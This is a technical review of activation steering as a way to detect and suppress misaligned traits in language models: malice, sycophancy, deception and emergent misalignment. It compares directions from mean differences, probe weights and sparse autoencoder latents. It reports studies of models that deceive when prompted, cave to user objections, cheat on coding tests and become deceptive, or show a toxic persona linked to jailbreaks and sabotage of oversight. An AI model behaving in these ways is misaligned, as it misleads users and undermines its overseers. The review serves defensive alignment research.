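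In Gemma, averaging the positive activations without subtracting anything gave a success rate of 0.288. Subtracting neutral examples raised it to 0.601, and subtracting tails raised it to 0.863. In the same order, the rates were 0.168, 0.348 and 0.546 in Llama, and 0.406, 0.584 and 0.725 in Qwen. The gain is smaller against a better baseline, an ordinary difference of means on Gemma's simpler prompts, which had already reached 0.767.

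For malice, tail subtraction confounds the trait with obedience, because only the full prompt contains an instruction. Opposing system prompts reduce this confound. Obedience helps to induce a behaviour, so it raises the success rate. But subtracting the same direction from a model that is malicious without instructions could make it less obedient and leave much of the malice in place.

*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) uses a similar subtraction for sycophancy, but without instructing the model to be sycophantic. It starts from prompts in which a user makes a false claim and the model gives in. It identifies the five tokens that pushed the model most strongly towards its answer, replaces them with padding, and subtracts the activation at the last token of the altered prompt from the activation at the last token of the original. The difference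 may reflect the content of the replaced words as well as the sycophancy.

A direction read just before an answer can also encode the next token. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built directions from multiple-choice questions about whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected, then changed which letter stood for which label. On average, steering favoured the original letter over the letter that now stood for the original label. When they instead read the activations at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, the push towards the original letter fell from 0.218 to 0.004 on their probability scale. Free-form answers have no option letters, but they have typical openings, so a malice direction read before the first word might partly encode the choice between "Sure" and "I'm sorry".

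Even "the last token" is ambiguous in a chat model, because several formatting tokens come between the user's question and the answer. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) compared four of these tokens in Llama-3.1-8B on 512 concepts. Average success at inducing a concept ranged from 26.6% to 61.3%, depending on the token. For personas, it was 33.4% at the final line break and 62.5% one token earlier. For fears, the best choice was the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Choosing the token with the highest attention to the instruction at each layer raised success to 78.2%.

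*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that the mean over tokens works better than the last token for steering a model between languages. This is plausible because every word of a text shows its language.

### From inducing to suppressing

Ye and colleagues only scored attempts to induce a behaviour in ordinary chat models. They did not test a misaligned model or subtract a direction to remove a trait. Their seven persona targets are happy, angry, excited, sad, flattering, emoji-heavy and full of rhetorical questions. Flattery is the closest to sycophancy, though a model can flatter a user without endorsing a false belief. The absurd answers, such as a recommendation to drink moonlight, are deliberately wrong but clearly not deceptive.

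The scores are also the best over a search grid, so they show what a source can achieve under favourable settings. To check this, Ye and colleagues chose layers and strengths on one set of questions and tested on another. The prompt-only source still beat the answer-only mean by 0.198 in Llama, 0.287 in Qwen and 0.281 in Gemma. The gap narrowed when Gemma-3-27B, a more lenient judge, regraded the outputs. For Gemma-2-9B, the answer-only score rose from 0.281 to 0.685 and the prompt-only score from 0.586 to 0.879. The answer-only source no longer failed under this judge, though it remained the weakest in every model.

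*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) offers some evidence that activations read before the answer can be used to suppress a behavior. It reports a direction in Llama-3.3-70B's activations, read before generation, that predicted which of two ways the model would respond. Adding this direction raised the rate of one response mode from 0% to 86%, and removing it cut that mode's natural rate by more than half. A random direction of equal length had no effect. The mode was a way of handling requests that touch on the model's values, not a misaligned trait.

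*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) compares a prompt direction and a response direction for suppressing sycophancy on 300 new questions. The prompt direction, applied at layer 15 to all prompt tokens, closed 54.5% of the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour. The response direction, applied at layer 20 while the model wrote its answer, closed 21.0%. Together they closed 74.9%, almost the sum of the two, which suggests that they act on largely separate parts of the behaviour. But the interventions also differed in layer, operation and tokens covered, so the source of the direction may not explain why the prompt direction closed more of the gap.

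Reading activations only from the prompt is also a problem when a misaligned fine-tune gives harmful answers only some of the time. Suppose it answers the same medical question ten times and gives dangerous advice in four of the answers. The activation at the prompt's last token is the same each time and only the answer tokens differ, so the contrast between harmful and harmless runs is zero. An experimenter could instead contrast questions that usually bring out harm with questions that don't, but would then have to separate the malice from the subject matter.

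### The disagreement with persona vectors

Ye and colleagues say that Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, examined the effect of source text for only a few traits and reached a different conclusion. The persona-vector recipe averages activations over the answer tokens, and Ye and colleagues compare it to their weakest condition, answer-only. But the recipe keeps the system prompt and question in context while the model processes the answer, whereas the answer-only condition deletes the prompt. The recipe also differs from the prompt-with-answer mean, which includes the prompt's own tokens. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) notes that including those tokens mixes the wording of the instruction into the direction.

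None of the six conditions therefore tests a persona vector. The two kinds of state may also overlap considerably. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), projecting the last prompt token's activation onto a persona vector predicts how strongly the answer will show the trait. A direction averaged over answers must then contain something already present before the answer starts.

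Other work on sycophancy favours answer text. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reads the token that ends the answer because it treats sycophancy as a property of the whole response, and it reports that this token gives the most stable signal. But that check measured how well directions separated examples and agreed across two subjects, so it concerns detection more than steering. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) does test steering. Of the three differences of means it compared, the one that steered most effectively and kept the text most coherent came from replies that stated the agreement or disagreement, as in "You're right, I apologize for the mistake", before giving the answer. Ye and colleagues could count this as support, since a model that has just apologised is about to give in, but their account would then be hard to refute with any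 answer longer than a word.

A direct test would use one set of prompts and answers to compute three differences of means: from the last prompt token, from the answer tokens with the prompt in context, and from the same answer tokens with the prompt deleted. This would take little extra work, since *Persona Matters* (2026) already computes the first two from the same runs, although it reports results only for the answer average. The experimenter would then add each direction to the original model and subtract it from a misaligned fine-tune, with the usual controls on layers, strength and coherence.

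If Ye and colleagues are right about traits as well as styles, the direction read from the last prompt token should suppress a trait more than the direction averaged over the answer, and removing the last-token direction from the answer average should eliminate most of the average's effect. If the answer average does as well or better with its prompt in context, and fails only when the prompt is deleted, then the poor answer-only scores came from the missing prompt and are weak evidence against persona vectors. The experimenter would also need to apply every direction to both the prompt tokens and the answer tokens, because a direction read before the answer may work best when applied there.

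## Directions from probe weights

A probe is a linear classifier trained to separate malicious text from harmless text, whereas a difference of means is computed without checking how well it separates them. Training produces one weight for each number in the activation, so the weights form a vector that an experimenter can add or subtract like any other steering direction.

### How a classifier becomes a steering direction

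The usual probe is a logistic regression. For an activation h it computes

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where w holds the weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the text shows the trait. The training data are labelled activations, with y = 1 for text that has the trait and y = 0 for text that doesn't. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

L = −Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + c|w|²

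The sum grows when the probe is confident and wrong, and the last term keeps the weights small. Each training step changes w in proportion to

Σ (y − p) h − 2c w

During training, a malicious example with a low p, the probe's predicted probability that an example is malicious, moves the weight vector w towards its activation. A harmless example with a high p moves w away from its activation. Examples that the probe already classifies correctly and with confidence have little effect on w, whereas a difference of means weights every example in a class equally.

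Adding αw to h raises the score w·h by α|w|², more than adding any other vector of the same length. If the model's later layers also depend on this score, the model's behaviour should change too. Training the probe doesn't ensure this, because it only compares p with the labels and never changes an activation to see what the model then writes.

In 2023, in work on inference-time intervention, Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes to pick out attention heads that carry information about truth, then shifted the activations of those heads. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark studied the geometry of true and false statements the same year. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, cite both studies for the finding that a difference of means can steer better than a trained probe.

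### Why the best detector can point elsewhere

Let Δμ be the difference of means and Σ the covariance within each class, which records how much each dimension varies among examples of the same kind and which dimensions vary together. Scoring activations along a direction w puts the class averages wᵀΔμ apart, while the scores within a class have a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw). The separation, in standard deviations, is

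d(w) = wᵀΔμ / √(wᵀΣw)

Braun computed this quantity along the difference of means. To find the direction that maximises it, substitute u = Σ^(1/2) w. The separation becomes uᵀ(Σ^(−1/2)Δμ) / |u|, which is largest when u is parallel to Σ^(−1/2)Δμ. Converting back gives

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ, with a separation of √(ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ)

Statisticians call this direction the Fisher discriminant. It points the same way as Δμ if, for example, all dimensions vary equally and independently, but the dimensions of activations don't.

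Suppose there are only two dimensions. The first reflects malice but also rises with the length of the answer, and the second reflects only length. The classes differ by Δμ = (1, 0), both variances are 1, and the covariance is 0.9. Then Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1, −0.9) / 0.19, so the discriminant points along (1, −0.9). The table also gives the AUROC, the probability that a random malicious example scores higher than a random harmless one. The AUROC values assume normally distributed scores, and random guessing would give 0.5.

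| | Difference of means (1, 0) | Discriminant (1, −0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between class averages | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 1 | 0.44 |
| Separation | 1 | 2.29 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Change in the second dimension when steering lowers the first by 1 | 0 | +0.9 |

On the first dimension alone, a long harmless answer can score as high as a short malicious one. Subtracting 0.9 times the second dimension removes most of the effect of length, so the scores of harmless and malicious answers overlap far less, which makes malicious answers easier to detect.

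Steering along the same direction to lower the first dimension by 1 also raises the second by 0.9, which might make the answers longer, although the classes do not differ in the second dimension. Because the two dimensions normally rise and fall together, the push also moves the activation towards a combination that rarely occurs in real text. Measured against the natural spread of the data, the push covers a distance of 4.2, compared with 2.3 for a push along Δμ that lowers the first dimension equally.

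Multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance undoes the tilt, since Σ(1, −0.9) = (0.19, 0), which is parallel to Δμ. Haufe and colleagues explained the distinction in 2014 for brain imaging, where researchers had been tempted to read a classifier's weights as a map of brain activity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) cite Haufe and colleagues as the reason for building steering directions from class averages, even though they had already trained probes on the same activations.

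A trained probe need not match the discriminant exactly. With normally distributed classes, equal covariances and unlimited data, logistic regression gives Σ⁻¹Δμ. Real experiments usually have fewer examples than dimensions, so many boundaries separate the training data perfectly, and a lightly penalised probe tends towards the one with the widest margin. Under a very heavy penalty, p stays almost the same for every example, and the training rule above makes w nearly proportional to Δμ. Depending on the penalty, the same data can therefore produce weights close to the difference of means or far from it. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic regression and a discriminant to the same labels and got cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.84.

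### Between the discriminant and the difference of means

The 2023 comparisons tested two fixed directions. Sadeghi and Becker instead computed a whole series:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much the covariance affects the direction. As λ grows, the covariance matters less and the direction approaches Δμ. In the two-dimensional example, λ = 0 gives (1, −0.9), λ = 1 gives (1, −0.45) and λ = 100 gives about (1, −0.01). Because activation sizes differ greatly between models, λ is stated in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

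The experiments covered 13 values of λ, plus Δμ itself, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The two concepts were truthfulness, with true and false answers from TruthfulQA (a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions), and sentiment, with positive and negative Yelp reviews. Each direction's score as a probe was its AUROC on new examples. Its steering score for truthfulness was how far it raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, the steering score was how far it raised the likelihood of positive words relative to negative ones after "Overall, the experience was".

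To hold side effects equal across directions, the researchers increased each direction's steering strength until the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences had changed by a set KL divergence. This value was the same for every direction within a given model and concept, and ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0028 across them.

Detection worked best near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at Δμ. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best range for steering lay closer to Δμ than the best range for detection, and in 55 of those the two ranges did not overlap.

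The loss in steering effect from using the best detector is less stable. In the main runs, the probe and the steering used different texts. For sentiment, the probe used the first 120 words of a review, while steering began after 24 words and the closing phrase. A second set of runs used matching texts for both. The table gives steering effects as multiples of the effect of Δμ. The last two columns use one half of the test data to choose the best direction and the other half to measure its effect.

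| Concept | Model | λ = τ, original texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Best direction, original texts | Best direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
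| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With the original texts, an intermediate direction steered sentiment 27% to 56% better than Δμ. Matching the texts removed this gain in Llama and Gemma and reduced it in Qwen, so the gain came largely from the mismatch. Gemma's values for truthfulness under matched texts are high because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the effect of Δμ from 0.56 to 0.19, which makes the other directions look strong by comparison.

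The assumption that only the part of a push along Δμ changes behaviour explains most of the pattern. At λ = τ, the directions had cosine similarities of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, and the budget allowed pushing them 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as Δμ. Multiplying each direction's cosine similarity by its relative push strength predicts 0.33 to 0.63 of the effect of Δμ. Across all the directions, these predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or more in every case, but they were too low for sentiment and for Gemma, where other components must also change behaviour.

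Sadeghi and Becker computed all these directions from formulas, so their results apply to trained probes only to the extent that training produces similar weights. The false answers in TruthfulQA are misconceptions, so the truthfulness results are weak evidence about lying. Sadeghi and Becker also applied only weak steering to ordinary chat models and measured likelihoods. They did not test whether a direction suppresses a trait in free-form answers.

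Detection and steering also differed when directions were transferred between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between the activations of each pair of models on neutral text. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own above-chance AUROC, whereas a transferred difference of means kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect. Part of that loss may come from the map, which fitted the concept texts less well than the neutral ones.

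### Agreement and disagreement between probes and contrasts

Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other on how much probe weights differ from contrastive directions. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Niklas Herbster and colleagues trained logistic regressions to separate honest from dishonest replies and compassionate from dismissive ones. The weights closely matched the difference of means at every layer for both traits. Pan and colleagues compared probes and contrasts for four values in discussions of climate policy: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. Across layers 8 to 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, the average cosine similarity between the two kinds of direction was only 0.025 to 0.037, compared with an average of 0.012 for random directions in a space of that size.

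The two studies fitted their probes to different things. Herbster and colleagues computed both directions from the same activations, so only the method differed. Their 50 honesty scenarios also gave only 100 averaged activations, far fewer than the model has dimensions. With so little data, a probe can learn little about the covariance, which may explain why its weights stayed near Δμ.

Pan and colleagues trained their probes on 1,255 questions, labelled by whether each question involves a value. They computed their contrast direction without those labels, as the difference in average activations between answers to the same questions under a persona prompt that stressed the value and under a neutral prompt. A question about persuading a landlord to install insulation involves economics whatever the answer stresses, so there was no reason to expect the probe weights to match the contrast direction.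 The corresponding mistake for malice would be to train a probe on whether the user's question concerns poison and expect its weights to match the difference in activations between a villain's answers and ordinary ones.

The low cosines therefore can't show that detection and steering require different directions. Pan and colleagues conclude that they do and call the probe directions "causally inert", but their own steering test on Llama-3.2-3B contradicts this. A judge compared steered answers with unsteered ones and found more emphasis on the intended value in 55.5% of comparisons with probe weights and 55.2% with the persona contrast. Both effects are small, since 50% means no change, but they are nearly equal.

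### Spillover between values

Pan and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether steering towards one value also changes the others. The persona contrasts for their four values overlapped heavily, with cosine similarities of 0.54 to 0.87 in Llama-3.2-3B. Steering along one of these directions therefore also moves the activation along the others. Pan and colleagues attribute the overlap to a shared tendency to sound opinionated, which every persona prompt brings out.

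Their correction uses the matrix G of cosine similarities between the directions. If r lists the wanted movement along each direction, the experimenter uses the strengths

α = G⁻¹ r

Suppose the directions for malice and sycophancy have a cosine similarity of 0.7, and an experimenter wants to move an activation by −1 along malice without moving it along sycophancy. Subtracting the malice direction alone also moves the activation by −0.7 along sycophancy. To correct for this, the experimenter can use strengths of −1.96 for malice and +1.37 for sycophancy. The activation then moves by −1.96 + 0.7 × 1.37 = −1 along malice and −0.7 × 1.96 + 1.37 = 0 along sycophancy. The corrected push is 1.4 times as long as the original because its two parts partly cancel.

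In the test on Llama-3.2-3B, the judge decided for each value whether the steered or the unsteered answer stressed it more. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the steered answer.

| Direction | Corrected for overlap | Intended value | Other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona contrast | No | 55.2% | 49.4% |
| Persona contrast | Yes | 56.8% | 42.9% |
| First principal component of contrasts | No | 53.3% | 49.6% |
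| First principal component of contrasts | Yes | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| Probe weights | No | 55.5% | 49.7% |

Pan and colleagues subtract the last column from the one before it and report that the correction raised this difference from 5.9 to 14.0 points for the persona contrast. Almost all of the gain comes from the other values falling below 50%. The uncorrected contrast was already close to ideal in specificity on average, and the correction made it less specific by suppressing values it was not meant to suppress. These averages may hide rises and falls that cancel out, though. The correction worked more as intended on the principal components, where it raised the intended value and left the others near 50%.

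The probe directions for different values were nearly independent, with no cosine similarity above 0.21. If overlap between directions caused the spillover, the probe directions should have affected other values less than the persona contrasts did, but spillover was 49.7% with the probe directions and 49.4% with the persona contrasts. This agrees with Raj's finding that cosine similarity predicts spillover poorly.

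The correction mattered more when Pan and colleagues worked with eight or ten values. Uncorrected steering then raised the other values more than the intended one, while corrected steering raised the intended value more, by a difference of 9.0 points with eight values and 6.7 with ten. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B with four values, the correction increased this difference for the persona contrast only from 1.0 to 3.4 points. Instructing the smaller model to stress a value gave 16.9 points, which was not significantly different from the 14.0 points for corrected steering.

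An experimenter could use the same method to protect a harmless trait, such as bluntness, while suppressing malice, by computing a direction for bluntness and setting the desired movement along it to zero. This guarantees no movement along that direction at the steered layer, but the effect on the answers still needs to be tested.

### Whether a high detection score predicts control

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested a form of sycophancy in which a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it when the user objects. They asked eight models factual questions from a pool of 568 and followed each correct answer with an objection, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Other objections cited an expert, expressed disappointment or appealed to what other people think.

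Their direction is a difference of means, although they scored it like a probe. For each question on which the model sometimes held firm and sometimes switched to a wrong answer, they took the activations at the last prompt token and subtracted those that preceded holding firm from those that preceded switching. They then averaged over questions. To compute the AUROC, they left out one question at a time, refitted the direction and scored the left-out question's examples. They counted a direction as usable if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and better than with shuffled labels. None of the five models below 7 billion parameters reached that level, but all three larger ones did.

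They then projected the direction out of the residual stream at every layer in three of the models and asked new questions.

| Model | AUROC | Answers reversed before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

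Removing the strongest direction prevented about a quarter of the reversals in Qwen2.5-7B. The share of answers the model withdrew without replacing them also fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so it didn't just become evasive. This is direct evidence that sycophancy can be suppressed in an ordinary chat model, but most of it remained.

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's detection score predicts whether removing it has an effect. Three models are too few to establish this, and only one of the two null results is clear. The interval for Llama-3.1-8B excludes an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B, but the interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes it. Llama-3.1-8B also fell into repetition loops in 13% of its answers, both with and without the direction removed. The negative control was a weak direction in another model, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing an arbitrary direction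 from Qwen2.5-7B.

The direction may also reflect the wording of the objection. Each question appeared with each kind of objection only once, so any two outcomes for the same question followed different kinds of objection. As a check, Aamir and Bin Adil computed a separate direction within each kind. Every pair of these directions had a positive cosine similarity, which suggests that they share something besides wording.

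Braun's finding that better separation goes with more reliable steering is compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's result that the best detector steers poorly, because the two concern different comparisons. Across behaviours or models, a high AUROC for the difference of means (Δμ) suggests that the model represents the behaviour distinctly, so a single direction has a good chance of working. For one behaviour in one model, tilting the direction to cancel noise raises the AUROC without making the direction better at changing behaviour. An experimenter can therefore use the AUROC of Δμ to judge whether steering is likely to work for a trait, but not to choose among directions for that trait.

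In tests by Sadeghi and Becker, all six differences of means steered their model in the intended direction, even though AUROCs were as low as 0.60. An AUROC cut-off of 0.70 is therefore not a general rule for when steering will work.

A probe can also have a high AUROC when a shared steering direction has no effect. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer at once, and recorded which activations produced the correct answer. Probes predicted this for new questions with an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B. Directions computed separately for each question raised accuracy from 46% to 85%, although computing them required knowing the correct answer. Averaging those directions over a task left accuracy at 46%, because the direction that helped differed from question to question, even though the probes had found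 a pattern that the questions share.

### Steering away from deception with probe weights

Herbster and colleagues directly test steering with the weights of a deception probe. In their training scenarios, a system prompt tells the model that it made a specific mistake earlier, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user then asks about it. The honest and dishonest versions of the prompt differ only in the closing instruction, which is either to report truthfully or to deflect. They train the probe to distinguish the model's own honest replies from its dishonest ones, using activations averaged over each reply.

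A probe supplies a decision boundary as well as a direction, and Herbster and colleagues use it to decide which tokens to steer. Let v be the weight vector scaled to length one, ρ = h·v the position of a token along it, and m the position of the boundary. Tokens on the honest side, with ρ ≥ m, stay as they are. The first of two rules moves every other token to a fixed target s on the honest side:

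h' = h + (s − ρ)v

The second reflects the token across the boundary, with α = 1 for a full reflection:

h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

The reflection rule barely changes tokens near the boundary, while tokens far on the dishonest side move a long way.

Both rules, and ordinary steering that shifts every token equally, made Llama-3.3-70B much more honest under prompts that told it to deceive. Ordinary steering damaged general abilities the most and caused more repetition in long conversations. The target rule also harmed Llama's abilities, because many tokens of ordinary text lie near the boundary or on its dishonest side. The boundary of a probe trained only on confessions and evasions may not suit other text, such as a request for a recipe.

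Another option is to use the probe to choose when to steer and the difference of means as the steering direction. Sadeghi and Becker tried this with a direction that makes models say they don't know an answer. In Llama, steering on every question raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 44 percentage points on questions where the model had been wrong and unsure, but lost 7.5% of the correct answers. Steering only on questions the probe flagged raised the share by 29 points and lost 2.5%. Steering more weakly on every question raised it by 25 points for the same 2.5% loss. The probe's advantage was larger in Qwen (25 points against 12) and smaller in Gemma (17 against 15).

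The honesty direction also worked outside its training scenarios. On MASK, the target rule raised Llama's honesty from 53.6% to 81.2%, and the reflection rule raised it to 75.5%. Herbster and colleagues also tested the direction in a text version of Among Us, in which two impostors deceive the rest of the crew. Steering only the impostors raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with the reflection rule. Some of that increase may come from the impostors making worse decisions in general, rather than from greater honesty.

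Herbster and colleagues tested the honesty direction on misalignment acquired in training by applying it to a copy of Llama-3.3-70B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. They had computed the direction from the original model, so they needed no examples from the misaligned one. Steering raised the copy's MASK honesty from 46.2% to 79.4% with the target rule and to 74.6% with the reflection rule. They infer that fine-tuning leaves the honesty direction largely intact.

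Both scores are far above the original model's 56.3%, so steering did more than undo the fine-tuning. A general push towards honesty could produce that result even if the fine-tuning had worked through other directions. MASK also measures lying, not malice, so the model might openly admit to giving harmful advice and keep giving it. Because the probe weights nearly coincide with the difference of means, the result supports both sources of steering directions about equally.

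## Directions from sparse autoencoder latents

Probes and differences of means both start from examples sorted by trait. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large set of directions from unsorted text. Most of these directions have nothing to do with malice, deception or sycophancy, so the experimenter has to search for the few that are useful. In OpenAI's study of GPT-4o, the search covered 2.1 million directions.

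### How an autoencoder rebuilds an activation

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a long list z with one number per latent, and a decoder, which rebuilds h from that list. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses a simple version:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)  and  ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation, W_e, W_d, b_e and b_d are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

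|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ |z_k|

The first term grows with the reconstruction error and the second with the total activity of the latents, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation from a few active latents. For GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues limited the number of active latents more directly, by setting all but 64 to zero for each token.

The decoder has a separate vector d_k for each latent k, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of these vectors:

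ĥ = b_d + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Ustaomeroglu and Qu describe the decoder vectors as a learned dictionary of feature directions. Raising latent k by α changes the reconstruction by αd_k, where d_k is that latent's decoder vector, so adding αd_k to the residual stream imitates the effect of text on which the latent is more active. The encoder's weights for latent k detect the feature, much as a probe's weights do, and may point in a different direction from d_k.

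This training uses no trait labels. A latent for villainous speech can still appear, because a recurring pattern can be rebuilt with fewer active latents if it has its own. Suppose activations had two dimensions and villains' lines typically produced (1.2, 1.6). With latents only along the two axes, the autoencoder must use both, at activations of 1.2 and 1.6. With an extra latent along (0.6, 0.8), it can use that one alone, at an activation of 2. The extra latent helps only when the pattern occurs, so a pattern that is rare in the training text may never get its own latent.

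### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, the version before chat training, using 136 billion tokens of pre-training text, because they expected the concepts behind emergent misalignment to form during pre-training. They then applied the same autoencoder to the chat model before and after the fine-tuning that misaligned it.

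They first ranked the latents by how much fine-tuning had raised their activation. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might bring out misalignment, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each latent, they averaged the activation over all tokens outside the system message and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. They then averaged the differences over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously bad advice in different fields and one on insecure code.

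They then tested the 1,000 latents with the largest rise by steering. They added each latent's decoder vector to every token in the original GPT-4o, at 0.4 times the typical size of an activation in that layer. For the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and kept the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They then selected the ten latents that controlled misalignment most strongly. The table lists these from strongest to weakest.

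| Rank by rise | Name | Text on which the latent is most active |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| 89 | Sarcastic advice | Satire recommending reckless or unethical schemes |
| 31 | Sarcasm/satire | Sarcastic tone in reported speech |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic banter |
| 340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic reversals of common sense |
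| 274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction about pop-culture franchises |
| 401 | Miscellaneous fiction | Narrative prose of mixed genres |
| 249 | Understatement | Played-down events in fiction |
| 269 | Scathing review | Snarky, negative reviews |
| 573 | First-person narrative | Reflective first-person prose and dialogue |

None of the nine latents that rose more than the toxic persona latent made the final list, but the latent ranked 573rd did. A large rise therefore helps narrow the search but is weak evidence that a latent controls the behaviour.

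The filter also favours latents that induce misalignment, because Wang and colleagues chose the final 40 by steering the original model towards misalignment. They may have discarded a latent that suppresses misalignment well but induces little of it.

The ranking requires prompts that bring out the misbehaviour, which a developer may lack when the problem is unknown. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking using 100 examples from each fine-tuning data set. The toxic persona latent and the three strongest sarcasm latents ranked between 45th and 73rd, but two of the ten latents fell outside the top 1,000. The steering test still required the misalignment prompts.

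### Suppressing misalignment with the toxic persona latent

In pre-training text, the toxic persona latent is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it is highly active on jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model ignore its restrictions), particularly those that assign the model an unrestricted character to play. Its peak activation separates these persona jailbreaks from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o towards the latent, it produced answers like those of a comic villain. Its response to a prompt offering one wish included "unlimited control over the lives of all people."

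Subtracting the latent reduced misalignment more in some fine-tuned models than in others. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports almost complete suppression in the model trained on insecure code and less in the one trained on bad legal information. The insecure-code model may have been easier to repair because it started out less misaligned than the bad-advice models. The 10% limit on incoherence applied here too.

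Retraining was a strong alternative to steering in this case. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. OpenAI compares single-vector steering to a "blunt instrument", because answers were sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly when the steering was strong enough to induce misalignment.

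Another experiment suggests why fine-tuning raises this latent. When Wang and colleagues artificially raised it in the original GPT-4o, without changing any weights, the model's prediction error fell on every data set of bad advice and rose on almost every data set of good advice. Fine-tuning on bad car maintenance advice can therefore lower the error by strengthening a general villainous character, which also leads the model to suggest bank robberies and Ponzi schemes.

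The latent's activation also increased substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. This early increase makes the latent useful for monitoring, but it doesn't show that subtracting the latent would prevent the later misalignment.

### Which misbehaviour each latent controls

Two models can have the same misalignment score but misbehave in different ways, so Wang and colleagues used a broader set of prompts to measure several kinds of misbehaviour separately, including illegal recommendations, factual errors and absurd answers.

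Adding the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. Adding the sarcasm/satire latent increased factual errors, and absurd answers were most sensitive to the latent for sarcasm in fiction. The latents therefore affect different behaviours, although the decoder vectors of the sarcasm latents partly overlap.

When Wang and colleagues added individual latents to the original model, none produced the same pattern of misbehaviour as any fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning on obviously bad advice tended to activate the sarcasm/satire and sarcasm-in-fiction latents, while subtly bad advice tended to activate the understatement latent. Subtracting the toxic persona latent from a model trained on subtly wrong medical advice might therefore stop it from recommending crimes but not from giving wrong dosages. This is only a prediction, because the patterns were measured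 by adding latents to the original model rather than subtracting them from a fine-tuned one.

Deception also seems to involve a different latent from villainy. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on their tests. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment measure but became more deceptive, for example by confidently answering questions that required tools it could not use. A latent that is highly active in conversations where one character lies to another was the second-best at inducing this behaviour in the original GPT-4o. The toxic persona latent did not induce it, although it increased invented facts and sabotage of human oversight. A developer who checked only the toxic persona latent's effect on malice could therefore miss the deception.

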